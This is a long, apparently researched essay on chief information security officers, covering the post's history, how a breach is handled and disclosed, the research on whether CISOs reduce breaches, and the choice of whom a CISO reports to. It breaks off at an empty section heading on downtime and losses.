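# Chief information security officers: reporting lines, breach outcomes and personal prosecution

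## What a chief information security officer does and how companies answer for breaches

A chief information security officer (CISO), or security chief, is the executive responsible for protecting a company's data and the computer systems that hold it. The CISO directs the staff who control access to those systems, watch for intruders, fix weak points and respond to break-ins. Some companies use the title chief security officer. That title often comes with added responsibility for buildings and for keeping the business running in an emergency, according to *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) by IANS, an advisory firm for security executives. An AI company may also have a safety chief, who assesses and limits the dangers of its models.

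Anyone who has to design, hold or judge the post needs to know whether it reduces breaches, whether a higher rank or access to the board reduces them further, and what its holder can be punished for. A CISO's legal risk doesn't depend only on how well the company prevents breaches. Companies with excellent CISOs can still suffer them, and a CISO can face trial over what the company told a regulator after a breach, even if its defenses were no worse than usual.

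### The duties and origin of the post

Most companies can define the CISO's job as they like, but financial firms in New York cannot. The New York Department of Financial Services' *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) defines a CISO as a "qualified individual" who oversees and carries out the firm's cybersecurity program and enforces its cybersecurity policy. Every covered firm must designate one, though the person may work for an affiliate or an outside contractor. The section on *Cybersecurity governance* in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations also requires the CISO to report in writing to the firm's senior governing body at least once a year.

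A CISO may be responsible for security without deciding which risks the company takes. IANS recommends that the CISO explain a risk clearly and take a personal position on it, and that business leaders then decide whether to accept it, reduce it or transfer it (by buying insurance, for instance). Under this arrangement, a CISO may warn that an old payment system is unsafe, fail to get it replaced, and still be the executive in charge of security when intruders break in through it.

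The title arose in the mid-1990s in response to a theft at Citicorp, the parent of Citibank. In June 1994, the bank discovered that intruders had broken into the system corporate customers used to move money between accounts. SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, an interview with the first CISO, Steve Katz, puts the illegal transfers at around $11 million, of which the bank lost $400,000. Citicorp kept the theft quiet, but it became public when the FBI sought to extradite the prime suspect, Vladimir Levin, from Britain.

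With news of the hack about to break, Citicorp's board told the chief executive to find someone who would prevent another. Katz had led the security department at Morgan Guaranty, another New York bank, since 1984. In early 1995 a recruiter called him about a job as chief information security officer, a title nobody had used before, as Katz recalled in *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023), an obituary from the professional body ISC2. He accepted before learning that the bank would announce the hack a month into his tenure. The press then named him along with the bank, and his wife told him his reputation was over, according to Cybersecurity Ventures' *Backstory of the World's First Chief Information Security Officer*.

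Katz's first task was to visit Citicorp's 20 biggest customers, tell them what had happened and describe what the bank was doing about it. By his account, none of them left. He then built a team of around 600 full-time and part-time staff. Katz always described the job as managing business risk, with security as one tool for it, and much of the profession still likes to describe itself that way.

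Citicorp hired a CISO because of a breach. *C-Suite Shuffle*, Puetz's article for the consultancy Protiviti, points out that attacks still drive such hiring. That makes the first question harder to answer, because companies with a CISO may already have been attacked.

Few of Katz's successors started with their board's support. Puetz writes that through the late 2000s most came up through the information technology (IT) department, and that in the post's first decade most reported to the head of IT and had no duties toward the board. Attacks then intensified and regulators began to write rules. In 2014 the federal regulator of national banks issued guidelines that separated the people who run a business from the people who check its risks, and large banks began to move their CISOs out of IT. IANS stresses that there is no standard hierarchy, but it describes a typical path in which security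 begins with a few specialists in IT operations, becomes a group with its own manager, and then is led by an executive who reports to the head of IT. Some companies later move that executive out of IT, and a few put the CISO on the leadership team, reporting to the chief executive.

### How the CISO differs from neighboring executives

The chief information officer (CIO) runs the company's technology. The post is about a decade older than the CISO's, according to *From Humble Beginnings*, a history from ISACA, an association of technology auditors and managers. The two jobs overlap and conflict. A CIO earns praise for introducing new systems quickly and cheaply, while a CISO often has to ask for delay and extra spending to make them safe. If the CISO works for the CIO, the CIO usually wins. Katz told SecurityWeek that a CIO once threatened to fire him for opposing a new system, and that he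 replied that the CIO could do so only after Katz had spoken to the board. SecurityWeek acknowledges that the story may be apocryphal.

The general counsel is the company's chief lawyer. When a breach occurs, the CISO establishes what happened, and the general counsel works out what the law requires the company to do. The general counsel represents the company, not the CISO, so if a CISO admits a mistake to the company's lawyers, the company may later choose to disclose that conversation to the government.

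A chief privacy officer decides what personal information the company may collect and how it may use it. The CISO protects that information, along with the company's other valuable assets, from people who should not have access. A company with flawless security can still violate privacy law by selling customer data without permission, and a theft of source code is a security breach even if the thieves take no customer records.

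### A breach from intrusion to notification

Security staff distinguish an incident from a breach. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study that draws on almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, insurers and police forces, defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A breach is an incident in which an unauthorized party is confirmed to have obtained data. Flooding a website with traffic until it fails is therefore usually an incident but not a breach. The report covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches. Legal definitions vary. Under some state laws, including New York's, access to personal data counts as a breach even if nobody can show that the intruder copied it.

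Suppose a retailer runs a file server with a known flaw. The software's maker has published a fix, but the retailer has not installed it.

**Intrusion.** An attacker uses the flaw to get in. This is now the most common way in. Excluding breaches caused by staff error or misuse, Verizon found that 31% began with an exploited flaw, compared with 13% for stolen or abused login credentials. By this stage, the CISO has already decided which flaws to fix first and how long to keep logs of network activity. Organizations fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws in Verizon's 2025 data, and the median time for a full repair was 43 days.

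**Detection.** Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response firm, covers the attacks that the firm investigated in 2025. In 52% of them the victim found the first evidence, in 34% an outsider alerted the victim, and in 14% the attacker did, typically with a ransom demand. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. The figures cover only intrusions that someone found and brought to Mandiant, so they exclude any that nobody has noticed.

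An early alert often looks trivial, but one criminal group may gain a foothold and pass it to a second, more dangerous group. The median time from foothold to handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. At the retailer, an analyst sees a single malware warning on the file server at two in the morning. Rules that the CISO wrote months before determine whether the analyst wakes anybody.

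**Investigation and escalation.** The security team now tries to remove the intruder and learn what the intruder took. The CISO must decide how to classify the event and whom to tell, such as the general counsel, the chief executive or perhaps the directors. The US standards agency NIST (2025) advises companies to build incident response into all their operations, which in practice means lawyers and business managers take part as well as engineers. But the lawyers and managers depend on the security team for facts. If the CISO describes the event as a contained malware problem, the general counsel may never ask whether customers need to hear about it.

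A company may also be unable to establish what an intruder took. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, while intruders who used one stealthy tool in Mandiant's cases stayed for an average of 393 days. Without the evidence, a company may have to assume the worst and disclose that, though it may be tempted to treat the lack of proof as a sign that little or nothing was taken.

If the attacker demands money, the company must also decide whether to pay. Some 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data did not.

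**Notification.** Several duties to notify may apply, each with its own trigger:

- All fifty states require companies to tell residents when an intruder has obtained certain kinds of personal data. Many breaches involve none. In manufacturing, Verizon found personal data in only 17% of breaches.
- A company with publicly traded stock must disclose an incident within four business days of judging it material, as DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025) explains. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days run from that judgment and not from the discovery, although the company may not delay the judgment unreasonably.
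- Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, will have to report serious incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. That rule was still under White House review in November 2026, and until it takes effect only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

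The CISO rarely makes the final decision on breach notification, but does supply the account that others use to make it. Most of the CISO's personal legal risk depends on whether that account was complete, who received it, and whether somebody shaped it to avoid a disclosure.

### The agencies that respond

A breached company is primarily the victim of the intruder's crime, and suffering a breach is not itself a federal crime. The government looks at whether the company took reasonable care to protect people's data and whether it told the truth.

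The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers by enforcing a statute against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." A company deceives consumers if it promises security that it does not provide. Its security practices are unfair if they cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC can demand documents and sworn answers. Its security cases usually settle, with the company accepting an order, often for 20 years, to run a proper security program and let outsiders assess it. Violating the order can bring heavy fines, but the FTC cannot send anyone to prison.

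Besides the four-day rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has since December 2023 required public companies to describe their cybersecurity preparedness in their annual filings, according to *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*, an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE. Five financial trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to repeal or narrow these rules, arguing among other things that no other single risk has its own disclosure requirement, according to the legal site freewritings.law. Repeal would leave in place the older law of securities fraud, which covers false statements about security. The SEC sues in civil court, where it can seek fines, the return of profits, and an order barring a person from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

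Only federal prosecutors, who work for the Department of Justice, can bring federal criminal charges. They mostly pursue the hackers, but they may also pursue a company's own employees who appear to have lied to the government or hidden a crime from it. The FTC and the SEC can each refer a case to them, and one breach can lead to civil and criminal investigations at the same time.

### Civil and criminal cases, companies and individuals

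In a civil case, the agency or a private party, such as a group of customers or shareholders, generally must show that its claim is more likely true than not. The loser may have to pay money or obey an order. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a convicted person can go to prison.

Either kind of case can name the company, an individual or both. A company is responsible for what its employees do within their jobs, so it can be liable even if no single executive did much wrong. An officer is generally responsible for what he or she personally did, ordered or said, or in some circumstances knew about and allowed. The company can often pay an officer's legal fees and sometimes a civil settlement, but it cannot serve the officer's sentence. Their interests may also diverge early, because a company that wants leniency has good reason to cooperate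 against its own former executive.

Nearly all breach cases are civil and name only the company. Two exceptions cause most of the anxiety among security chiefs. A jury convicted Joseph Sullivan of Uber of crimes related to concealing a breach, and the SEC sued Timothy Brown of SolarWinds over statements about the company's security but later dropped the case. Sullivan's case began with a civil FTC inquiry into Uber's security. The FTC cannot prosecute crimes, but corruptly obstructing a federal agency's proceeding is a crime even when the proceeding is civil.

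## Judging whether a security chief reduces breaches

Companies appoint CISOs to prevent breaches, but there is little evidence on whether the appointment works. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) cites a survey of Israeli companies in which those with more security controls (safeguards such as a second login step or an offline backup) were significantly less likely to suffer an incident. So a CISO who persuades a company to adopt more controls ought to reduce its breaches. It is less clear whether appointing a CISO changes what a company does, and the main studies of CISOs did not measure this.

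### What studies of CISOs have measured

Karanja (2017), in *The role of the chief information security officer*, studied US firms that suffered breaches between 2009 and 2015, using content analysis, which means sorting the statements in documents into categories and looking for patterns. Some of the firms responded to the breach by reorganizing their security and hiring a CISO. This helps explain why companies create the post, but the study can't show whether a CISO reduces breaches, because every firm in the sample had suffered one and there were no unbreached firms to compare them with.

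A much larger study, *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams* (Gao, Wattal and Thatcher, 2025), deals mainly with innovation. It examines what happens when a CISO joins the top management team, the small group of executives who run a company, at firms in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies. Gao's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons* (2023), contains an earlier version with detailed figures. That version covers 1,592 firms from early 2008 to the third quarter of 2020, which gives 70,650 quarterly observations. Gao searched executives' job titles for security roles at the rank of vice president or above, a generous definition of top management, and found one in 8% of the observations.

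Firms with a CISO had about 8% more approved patents, after Gao controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics and for changes in its size, research spending and other features. Mid-level security managers made no difference. Gao then tried to rule out a third factor, such as heavy investment in technology, that produces both CISOs and patents, by using only the variation in CISO appointments predicted by breaches and appointments at other firms in the industry. The estimate rose from 0.080 to 4.842, which, taken literally, means that a CISO multiplies a firm's patents by more than a hundred. Gao treats this as consistent with the main result, but it looks to me more like a sign that industry conditions affect patents in some way other than through the CISO.

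None of this concerns breaches at the firms themselves. The only breaches in the dissertation's patent analysis are those at other firms in the industry, which Gao used to predict CISO appointments. Gao measured security by counting security-related words in each firm's quarterly filings. The published article lists reduced security risk as one of three ways a CISO may help innovation, but this is a proposed explanation for the patents, and the article does not estimate how many breaches were avoided.

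Researchers can now use Item 1C, the cybersecurity section that public companies must include in their annual reports. Board Cybersecurity, a resource for company directors, searched 2,710 of the first such sections and found that 1,121, or 41%, mentioned a CISO or chief security officer. The filings run from August 2023 to March 2024, according to MSSP Alert's *CSO, CISOs No Mention in 40% of Large Companies' SEC Cybersecurity Filings*. Some of the other companies probably had a head of security too, but gave the person another title or didn't mention them. A researcher who assumes that none of these companies had a CISO will put some of them in the wrong group, and random mistakes of this kind make any real difference between the groups look smaller.

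In *From Oversight to Resilience*, Varghese and Bui (2026) are using a language model to extract from Item 1C whom the CISO reports to, how capable the CISO is, and how well the company can respond to an incident. They plan to link these to what happened after breaches, but have no results yet. The same document describes both the CISO and the company's ability to respond, so a company that is good at describing its security may score well on both. Adams and Moore note that lawyers and managers screen such filings carefully, and that many companies repeat generic text from year to year.

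Public companies are also a small share of the organizations that are attacked. Adams and Moore began with a database of 946 ransomware incidents between 2018 and 2021. After they removed duplicates and organizations that do not file US annual reports, 61 companies remained.

### Conflicting results on chief information officers

Researchers have studied CIOs more, who often oversee security, but the results conflict. In *The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches*, Smith, Tadesse and Vincent (2021) hand-collected data on the large US companies in the S&P 500 and found that firms that disclosed having a CIO were more likely to suffer a breach. This held after they matched firms on their likelihood of a breach and accounted for some firms being more likely than others to disclose a CIO.

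Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, found no relationship between having a CIO and breaches in S&P 1500 firms from 2005 to 2013. The presence of a CIO was one of their control variables, with a coefficient of −0.003 (p = 0.992). The same researchers later studied breaches from 2005 to 2017 in *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* and found that having a CIO in the top management team was associated with fewer breaches of every type they examined. Chief executives with a background in IT were associated with more reported breaches in the first paper but fewer in the second.

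The result from Smith and colleagues need not mean that CIOs do harm. A company that depends heavily on technology has more reason to appoint a CIO and name one in its filings, and it also has more systems to attack. Wang, Ngai and colleagues (2023), in *Information Technology Innovativeness and Data-Breach Risk*, point out that new technology creates more entry points and more uncertainty among employees. Matching helps only with differences that researchers can measure, and outsiders cannot easily measure how exposed a company's systems are. A CIO may also help the company notice breaches.

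The person in the post may also matter. According to a summary by the cybersecurity company Istari, Smith and colleagues found fewer breaches where the CIO had technology experience, sat on an outside board or had been CIO for longer. *Does CIO risk appetite matter?* (2019) links risk-averse CIOs to fewer breaches, especially where the chief executive is also risk-averse. A study that records only whether a company has a CIO or CISO averages over differences between the people who hold the job.

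Breaches in the public record are also rare. The 2017 sample contains 9,633 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) and 127 reported breaches, a rate of 1.3% a year. About 19 of these breaches occurred at firms with a CIO. Equilar's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2024) found that none of the large companies in the Equilar 100 disclosed an incident in 2019, 2020 or 2022, and that 5% did in 2023.

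With so few events, a study can easily miss a real benefit. Suppose a CISO cuts the reported breach rate by a fifth, from 1.3% to 1.04% a year. A study would need about 27,000 firm-years with a CISO and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Collecting that much data from the S&P 1500 would take 36 years, even if exactly half its firms had a CISO.

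### How better detection can look like worse security

Nearly all these studies count reported breaches, meaning those that somebody detected and made public, so their results are subject to detection bias. The reported rate is the chance that a company suffers a breach multiplied by the chance that the breach becomes public. A good CISO should lower the first chance, but also raises the second by installing monitoring, keeping logs for longer and telling the general counsel what happened.

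Some invented figures show how large it can be:

| | 1,000 firms without a CISO | 1,000 firms with a CISO |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 10% | 8% |
| Actual breaches | 100 | 80 |
| Share reported | 50% | 80% |
| Reported breaches | 50 | 64 |

The firms with a CISO have 20% fewer breaches but report 28% more, because the share they report is 1.6 times as high (0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28). A researcher who sees only the reports would conclude that CISOs make security worse. If the CISO raised the share reported to only 62.5%, both groups would report 50 breaches and the CISO would appear to have no effect.

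The error can also make a bad CISO look good. Suppose 50 breaches would have become public, and a CISO prevents none of them but keeps 10 from becoming public. Reports fall from 50 to 40, and the CISO appears to have cut breaches by 20%.

Disclosure seems to depend on the people in charge. In another essay in the dissertation, Gao studied breached public companies and found that higher pay for technology executives was associated with faster notification to the SEC, while higher pay for other executives was associated with slower notification. A study of reported breaches may therefore reflect differences in executives' willingness to disclose.

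In 2017, Haislip and colleagues found that firms with technically trained chief executives reported more breaches, while those with technically trained finance chiefs reported fewer. They attributed the first result to better detection and the second to better prevention. Both interpretations are plausible, but the counts would fit equally well if the first group had suffered more breaches and the second had detected fewer of theirs. The researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out this explanation for the first group.

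A board can make the same mistake if it judges its own CISO by the number of incidents reported, because it will punish one who has just installed better monitoring. It would learn more from how long intruders went unnoticed, or from paying outsiders to attack the company and seeing whether the security team catches them.

### How breaches lead to CISOs

A breach can also lead a firm to appoint a CISO, as it did at Citicorp and at some of the firms Karanja studied. This reverse causation can make CISOs appear to increase breaches.

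Suppose that 1,000 firms start the year without a CISO and that 100 of them suffer a breach. Of those 100, 50 then hire a CISO, as do 45 of the other 900. At the end of the year, 95 firms have a CISO, and 50 of them (53%) suffered a breach that year. Of the 905 firms without one, 50 (under 6%) did. Breaches appear more than nine times as common at firms with a CISO, even though no firm had a CISO when it was breached.

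Breaches also push technology executives out. *The impact of information security breach incidents on CIO turnover* reports that a breach caused by a system deficiency made a CIO's departure 72% more likely. A year-end list of who holds which post therefore partly reflects that year's breaches.

A researcher can avoid the simplest form of this error by recording the date of each appointment and counting only later breaches. But Gao's results suggest that dates are not enough. A firm was more likely to have a CISO in its top management team when other firms in its industry had suffered breaches. An increase of 0.1 in the average number of breaches per firm elsewhere in the industry went with a rise of about 3.4 percentage points in that likelihood. The likelihood also rose by about 1.9 points when the share of other firms with a CISO in the top team rose by 10 percentage points, though the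 statistical evidence for this is weaker. Gao did not test whether a firm's own breaches lead to an appointment.

A wave of attacks on hospitals might lead a hospital that has not been breached to hire a CISO, and criminals might then breach it six months later. The attacks led to both the appointment and the breach, so comparing this hospital with a manufacturer that faced few attacks would wrongly make the CISO seem responsible for the difference. This is not strictly reverse causation, because the appointment came before the breach.

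### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study needs companies that appointed a CISO for reasons unrelated to their own risk. It also needs a measure of breaches that does not depend on how well those companies detect and report them.

Random assignment would meet the first need. An insurer could choose at random which of its smaller customers receive a part-time CISO free of charge, and then compare them with the rest after several years. Large companies are unlikely to let a researcher choose their executives by lottery. For them, a legal requirement may be the best substitute. New York's rule for financial firms, for instance, applies whether or not anyone has attacked them. A researcher could follow firms that created the post only because of the rule, along with similar firms that the rule does not cover, and calculate:

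*effect = change in breach rate at firms that had to appoint a CISO − change in breach rate at the comparison firms*

If the rate fell from 10% to 7% in the first group and from 10% to 9% in the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of two percentage points. Subtracting the second fall from the first removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new kind of attack. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The New York rule also requires a whole security program, so the researcher would be estimating the combined effect of the program and the CISO.

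*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, by Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, uses the same method to study how companies change their security after an attack. It compares attacked firms with similar firms that were not attacked, over several years. It measures security with a commercial database of the security tools that companies deploy, which avoids relying on what companies write about themselves.

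Breaches are harder to measure from outside a company than tools are. Adams and Moore describe earlier studies that counted open ports (points where a network accepts outside connections), misconfigured machines and malicious traffic leaving a company's network. An outsider can observe these even if the company doesn't notice them, but they are signs of weakness and infection, and many breaches leave no such trace.

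Researchers could also count only the breaches that an outsider or the attacker revealed first, which made up 48% of the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025. This count would tend to overstate how much CISOs reduce breaches, because a CISO whose staff find intrusions early leaves fewer for outsiders to reveal. Since a count of all reported breaches tends to understate the effect, using both would at least give a plausible range.

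### Cheaper breaches and fewer breaches

Some of the older claims for CISOs come from studies of breach costs. The Ponemon Institute studied 2009 breaches in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Australia. Prince (2010) reported in *Data Breaches Less Costly with Strong CISO* that the cost per compromised record was 21% lower on average where a CISO led the response. The difference was 33% in the United States and 45% in Germany. PGP, which sold encryption software, commissioned the study, whose recommendations included encrypting portable devices.

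The 2011 edition, released with the security company Symantec, covered 49 US companies and left out breaches of more than 100,000 records. It estimated that having a CISO saved up to $80 per record, against an average cost of $194, according to SecurityWeek's *Breach Costs Fall, You Can Thank Your CISO*. Larry Ponemon, the institute's founder, rightly called the finding a "correlation." A company that can afford a CISO may also have better lawyers, better backups and a rehearsed response plan, any of which could explain the saving. Both studies are well over a decade old, and the companies that paid for or helped publish them sell security products.

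Cost per record is also a misleading measure. Part of the cost of a breach stays about the same however many records the intruder takes. Suppose every breach costs $1 million to investigate, plus $100 for each record. A breach of 10,000 records then costs $2 million, or $200 per record. A breach of 50,000 records costs $6 million, or $120 per record. If companies with CISOs tend to be larger and lose more records at a time, their breaches will look cheaper even when they cost more in total.

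IBM now publishes the series. For the 2025 edition, Ponemon studied 600 organizations breached between March 2024 and February 2025, according to IT Brew's *Finding good news in IBM's Cost of a Data Breach report* (2025). The average cost was $4.44 million, down 9% from the year before, and IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) attributes the fall to faster containment with AI-powered defenses. The 2026 edition covered 602 organizations and put the average at a record $4.99 million, up 12%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026). These averages combine organizations with and without a CISO, so neither the fall nor the rise is evidence about the value of the post.

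A sample made up entirely of breached organizations also cannot show what makes breaches less frequent. It leaves out companies that prevented every attack and companies that never noticed an intruder. Even within the sample, a low breach cost may be a bad sign, because a company can save much of the cost of detection and escalation by investigating poorly. That category, which includes investigation, was the largest component of breach costs in 2025 at $1.47 million, according to AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity*.

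Making breaches less expensive can save a company as much as making them less frequent. If a company has a 10% chance of a breach each year and a breach costs $4.44 million, its expected loss is $444,000 a year. A CISO who reduces the chance to 8% lowers that loss to about $355,000, and one who instead cuts the cost of a breach by 21% lowers it to about $351,000. In the second case, however, intruders still steal customers' data just as often. Lowering the company's costs may even make breaches worse for customers. In the 2011 study, companies that notified customers quickly, before assessing the breach thoroughly, paid an average of $33 more per record.

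## Choosing the reporting line and the access to the board

A company that appoints a CISO must choose the reporting line, meaning the boss who directs the CISO's work and sets the CISO's budget, pay and tenure. Many companies add a dotted line, a secondary duty to report to someone else, such as the chief risk officer. The company must also decide what the CISO may tell the board and whether other executives are in the room. Most of the confident advice that consultants and security chiefs give on these choices rests on weak surveys.

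### Where CISOs report now

Most CISOs work for the head of technology. IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 662 CISOs between April and November 2025 and found that 64% reported into IT and 36% to business leaders (Hildreth, *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*, 2026). Only 11% reported to the chief executive, and 5% each to the finance chief, the chief risk officer and the company's lawyers (CSO Online, *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines*, 2026).

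A CISO's rank and the size of the company both affect whom the CISO reports to. In the same survey, according to Sweeney in the trade publisher TechTarget, CISOs with executive titles were twice as likely as those at vice-president level to report to a business leader. In the previous year's figures from IANS, 35% of executive-level CISOs at companies with revenue of up to $1 billion reported to the chief executive, compared with 12% at larger companies. Small companies have fewer layers of management, so a CISO there may report to the chief executive even if nobody thinks security is especially important.

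By contrast, a survey for the software company Splunk found that 82% of CISOs reported directly to the chief executive, up from 47% in 2023, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *Splunk Report* (2025). The 500 security leaders surveyed came from ten countries, and some described themselves as board members, according to ADS's *Splunk and Oxford Economics release The CISO Report 2025*. A rise of 35 percentage points in so short a time seems more likely to reflect a change in who answered the survey than a change in how companies are run.

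Companies' annual reports to the SEC are a useful check, since a company can be penalized for a false one. *CISO Reporting Structure*, an analysis of these filings in the newsletter Material Incidents, covers 830 companies where a CISO led the security program. Only 432 named the CISO's boss. Nearly 40% of those named the CIO, and a combined 31% named the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the chief technology officer. So the chief executive's share must be well below Splunk's figure, at least among US public companies that disclose the reporting line.

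Companies also seem to place a CISO higher when they create the post than when they refill it. Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, used press releases and company reports to study 55 companies that hired a security chief between 2010 and 2014. Of the 35 people hired into new posts, 20 reported to the chief executive and 6 to the CIO. Of the 19 replacements, 6 reported to the chief executive and 10 to the CIO. Karanja and Rosso suggest that it is politically easier to give a new post a high rank than to change who an existing one reports to.

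The study did not follow any company from one CISO to the next, so this finding doesn't show that the post loses rank over time. The older posts may date from a period when nearly all CISOs worked in IT. The sample also favors companies that wanted publicity for the appointment. About 49% of the hires reported to the chief executive, more than four times the share in the latest IANS survey.

### The main options

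Leaving the CISO under the CIO has practical advantages. The CIO's staff run most of the systems that the CISO has to protect, and IANS notes that IT departments are used to large budgets and have staff who can manage big projects. The two executives can also settle a dispute about a software fix in one conversation. But TechTarget's *Ideal CISO reporting structure is to high-level business leaders* calls this reporting line typically the least effective option, because the CIO can veto what the CISO wants to do. Ellis, whom Fortune (2024) interviewed, also sees an "unhealthy tension" when the CISO has to set rules for all of the company's technology but the CIO oversees only the internal systems.

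When this arrangement fails, the company launches products first and adds security afterwards. It keeps postponing critical fixes until a less busy week. A director who compared the CISO's draft report with the version the board received might find that the worst risks had been described in milder terms.

Reporting to the chief executive gives the CISO access to the one person who can overrule every other executive, and it shows the rest of the company that security matters. But chief executives have little time, and IANS warns that a CISO who moves out of the IT department will need significant time and resources to run budgets and projects. A chief executive may also want a launch to go ahead, or bad news to stay quiet, even more than the CIO does. Joseph Sullivan was convicted even though he had direct access to Uber's chief executive. Signs of trouble include canceled meetings, IT managers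 who agree to the CISO's requests but never schedule the work, and serious risks that the chief executive accepts verbally, without a record.

A chief risk officer can weigh a possible breach against the company's other risks, such as bad loans or a failed supplier, and usually isn't responsible for launching systems. TechTarget recommends that the CISO report to the risk officer only where the company has a mature risk program and the risk officer reports to the chief executive. Those companies are mostly banks, drug makers and defense companies, and Material Incidents found few CISOs reporting to risk officers outside finance. If the risk department is weak, the CISO may end up filling in risk registers that no engineer reads, and the board would see tidy scores for each risk every quarter while the same flaws remained unfixed.

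A CISO can report to the general counsel, who already handles legal duties after a breach and has reason to take regulators seriously. Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor, told CSO Online that the CISO should ideally report to either the general counsel or the chief executive. The drawback of reporting to the general counsel is that it distances the CISO from IT. Lawyers rarely manage large technology budgets, and they may prefer that staff put less in writing, which makes problems harder to track. When the arrangement is failing, the security team sends warnings and nobody checks whether IT has acted on them.

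Equifax, the credit reporting company, tried this arrangement. Its security chief and CIO could not work together, so the company moved the security chief under the legal department, according to an account quoted by Krebs on Security (2018). Equifax kept the split after two new people took over the posts. In 2017 intruders used a flaw that Equifax had failed to fix and stole the personal data of more than 140 million people. Equifax then had its CISO report to the chief executive. The case shows the danger of using the reporting line to separate two people who don't get along, since their departments can stay divided after they leave.

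Other reporting lines are less common. A finance chief can make sure the company passes its audits, but TechTarget warns that security then tends to be treated as a cost to contain. The chief operating officer is a better choice if the CIO also reports to that officer, because the CISO and the CIO are then equals. ISACA's *The Role of the CISO and the Digital Security Landscape* advises against having the CISO report to the board's audit committee, because the committee would be managing work it also has to judge. The CISO can still brief the committee.

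### How serious the conflict of interest is

The usual argument for moving the CISO out of IT is that the CIO's interest in quick, cheap systems conflicts with the CISO's job. Levine compared a CISO under the CIO to a fire marshal who reports to someone whose bonus depends on cutting the number of sprinklers. Zach Lewis, the CISO of a health sciences university in St. Louis, told CSO Online that a CISO has to take systems down to fix them, while a CIO wants to keep them running. Karanja and Rosso add that a CISO may hesitate to report a flaw that makes the CIO look bad.

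Flavio Villanustre, the CISO of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, agrees that IT's incentives can leave security short of resources. But he warns that moving the CISO under the general counsel or finance chief could backfire by weakening cooperation with IT. A CISO outside IT can demand a software fix, but the engineers who install it work for the CIO. They also decide every day how to set up servers and who can access them, and they will make better decisions if security staff are close by.

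Reporting to the CIO creates a real conflict of interest, but it affects only part of the CISO's job. A CISO needs independence to judge whether a system is safe and report the answer to others, but needs cooperation to build a safe system. Moving the CISO out from under the CIO changes who settles disputes about fixes but doesn't end them. When the CISO works for the CIO, the CIO decides despite having a stake in the answer. If they are equals, the dispute goes to the chief executive, who may be willing to settle five of these a year but not five a week.

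A company can therefore leave its security engineers in IT and move out only the people who assess risk. It can also keep the CISO in IT and give them a written right to escalate serious disagreements. Some companies with revenue above $1 billion have put one person in charge of both security and IT, according to IANS's *The State of the CISO, 2025* (2025). This prevents disputes between two executives, but it lets the person who wants a system launched decide whether it is safe.

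Reporting into IT may limit a security chief's funding less than the conflict-of-interest argument suggests. In Forrester's *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs*, a summary of the research firm's survey data, 83% of respondents whose security chief reported to the chief executive or the board said they easily got the funding they needed, compared with 75% of those whose security chief reported into IT.

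### What the research can say about reporting lines

No study has isolated the effect of the CISO's reporting line on breaches. Gao reviewed the research in 2023 and found only one earlier study of that reporting line. *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2018) concerned internal auditors, who check whether a company follows its own rules. The auditors and the security staff got along better where the CISO reported outside IT. Companies where they got along better detected more security incidents, both before and after the incidents had caused serious harm.

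This is some evidence that independence helps a company find out what is going wrong. It can't show that independence prevents breaches, because a rise in detected incidents could mean better detection or more attacks. Steinbart and colleagues also found that management support for security was associated with better relations between the two groups. Managers who take security seriously may well move the CISO out of IT and encourage the auditors to cooperate, in which case the reporting line would be a sign of good management and not the cause of the improvement.

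Gao compared the two arrangements directly, but she measured profit as the outcome. She studied S&P 1500 companies outside the IT industry from 2016 to 2020 and counted security-related words in executives' presentations to investors. More of these words were associated with lower operating income when the CISO reported into IT, but there was almost no relationship when the CISO reported elsewhere. She suggests that a boss outside IT balances security against the needs of the business.

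The comparison rests on few cases. Gao could identify a CISO reporting outside IT in only 1.8% of the 12,979 quarterly observations, or about 230, and one reporting into IT in 2.9%. Executives may talk about security because the company has just had a breach, and the breach could reduce profits whoever the CISO reports to. A company can also raise its profits temporarily by underspending on security.

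### The claim about downtime and losses

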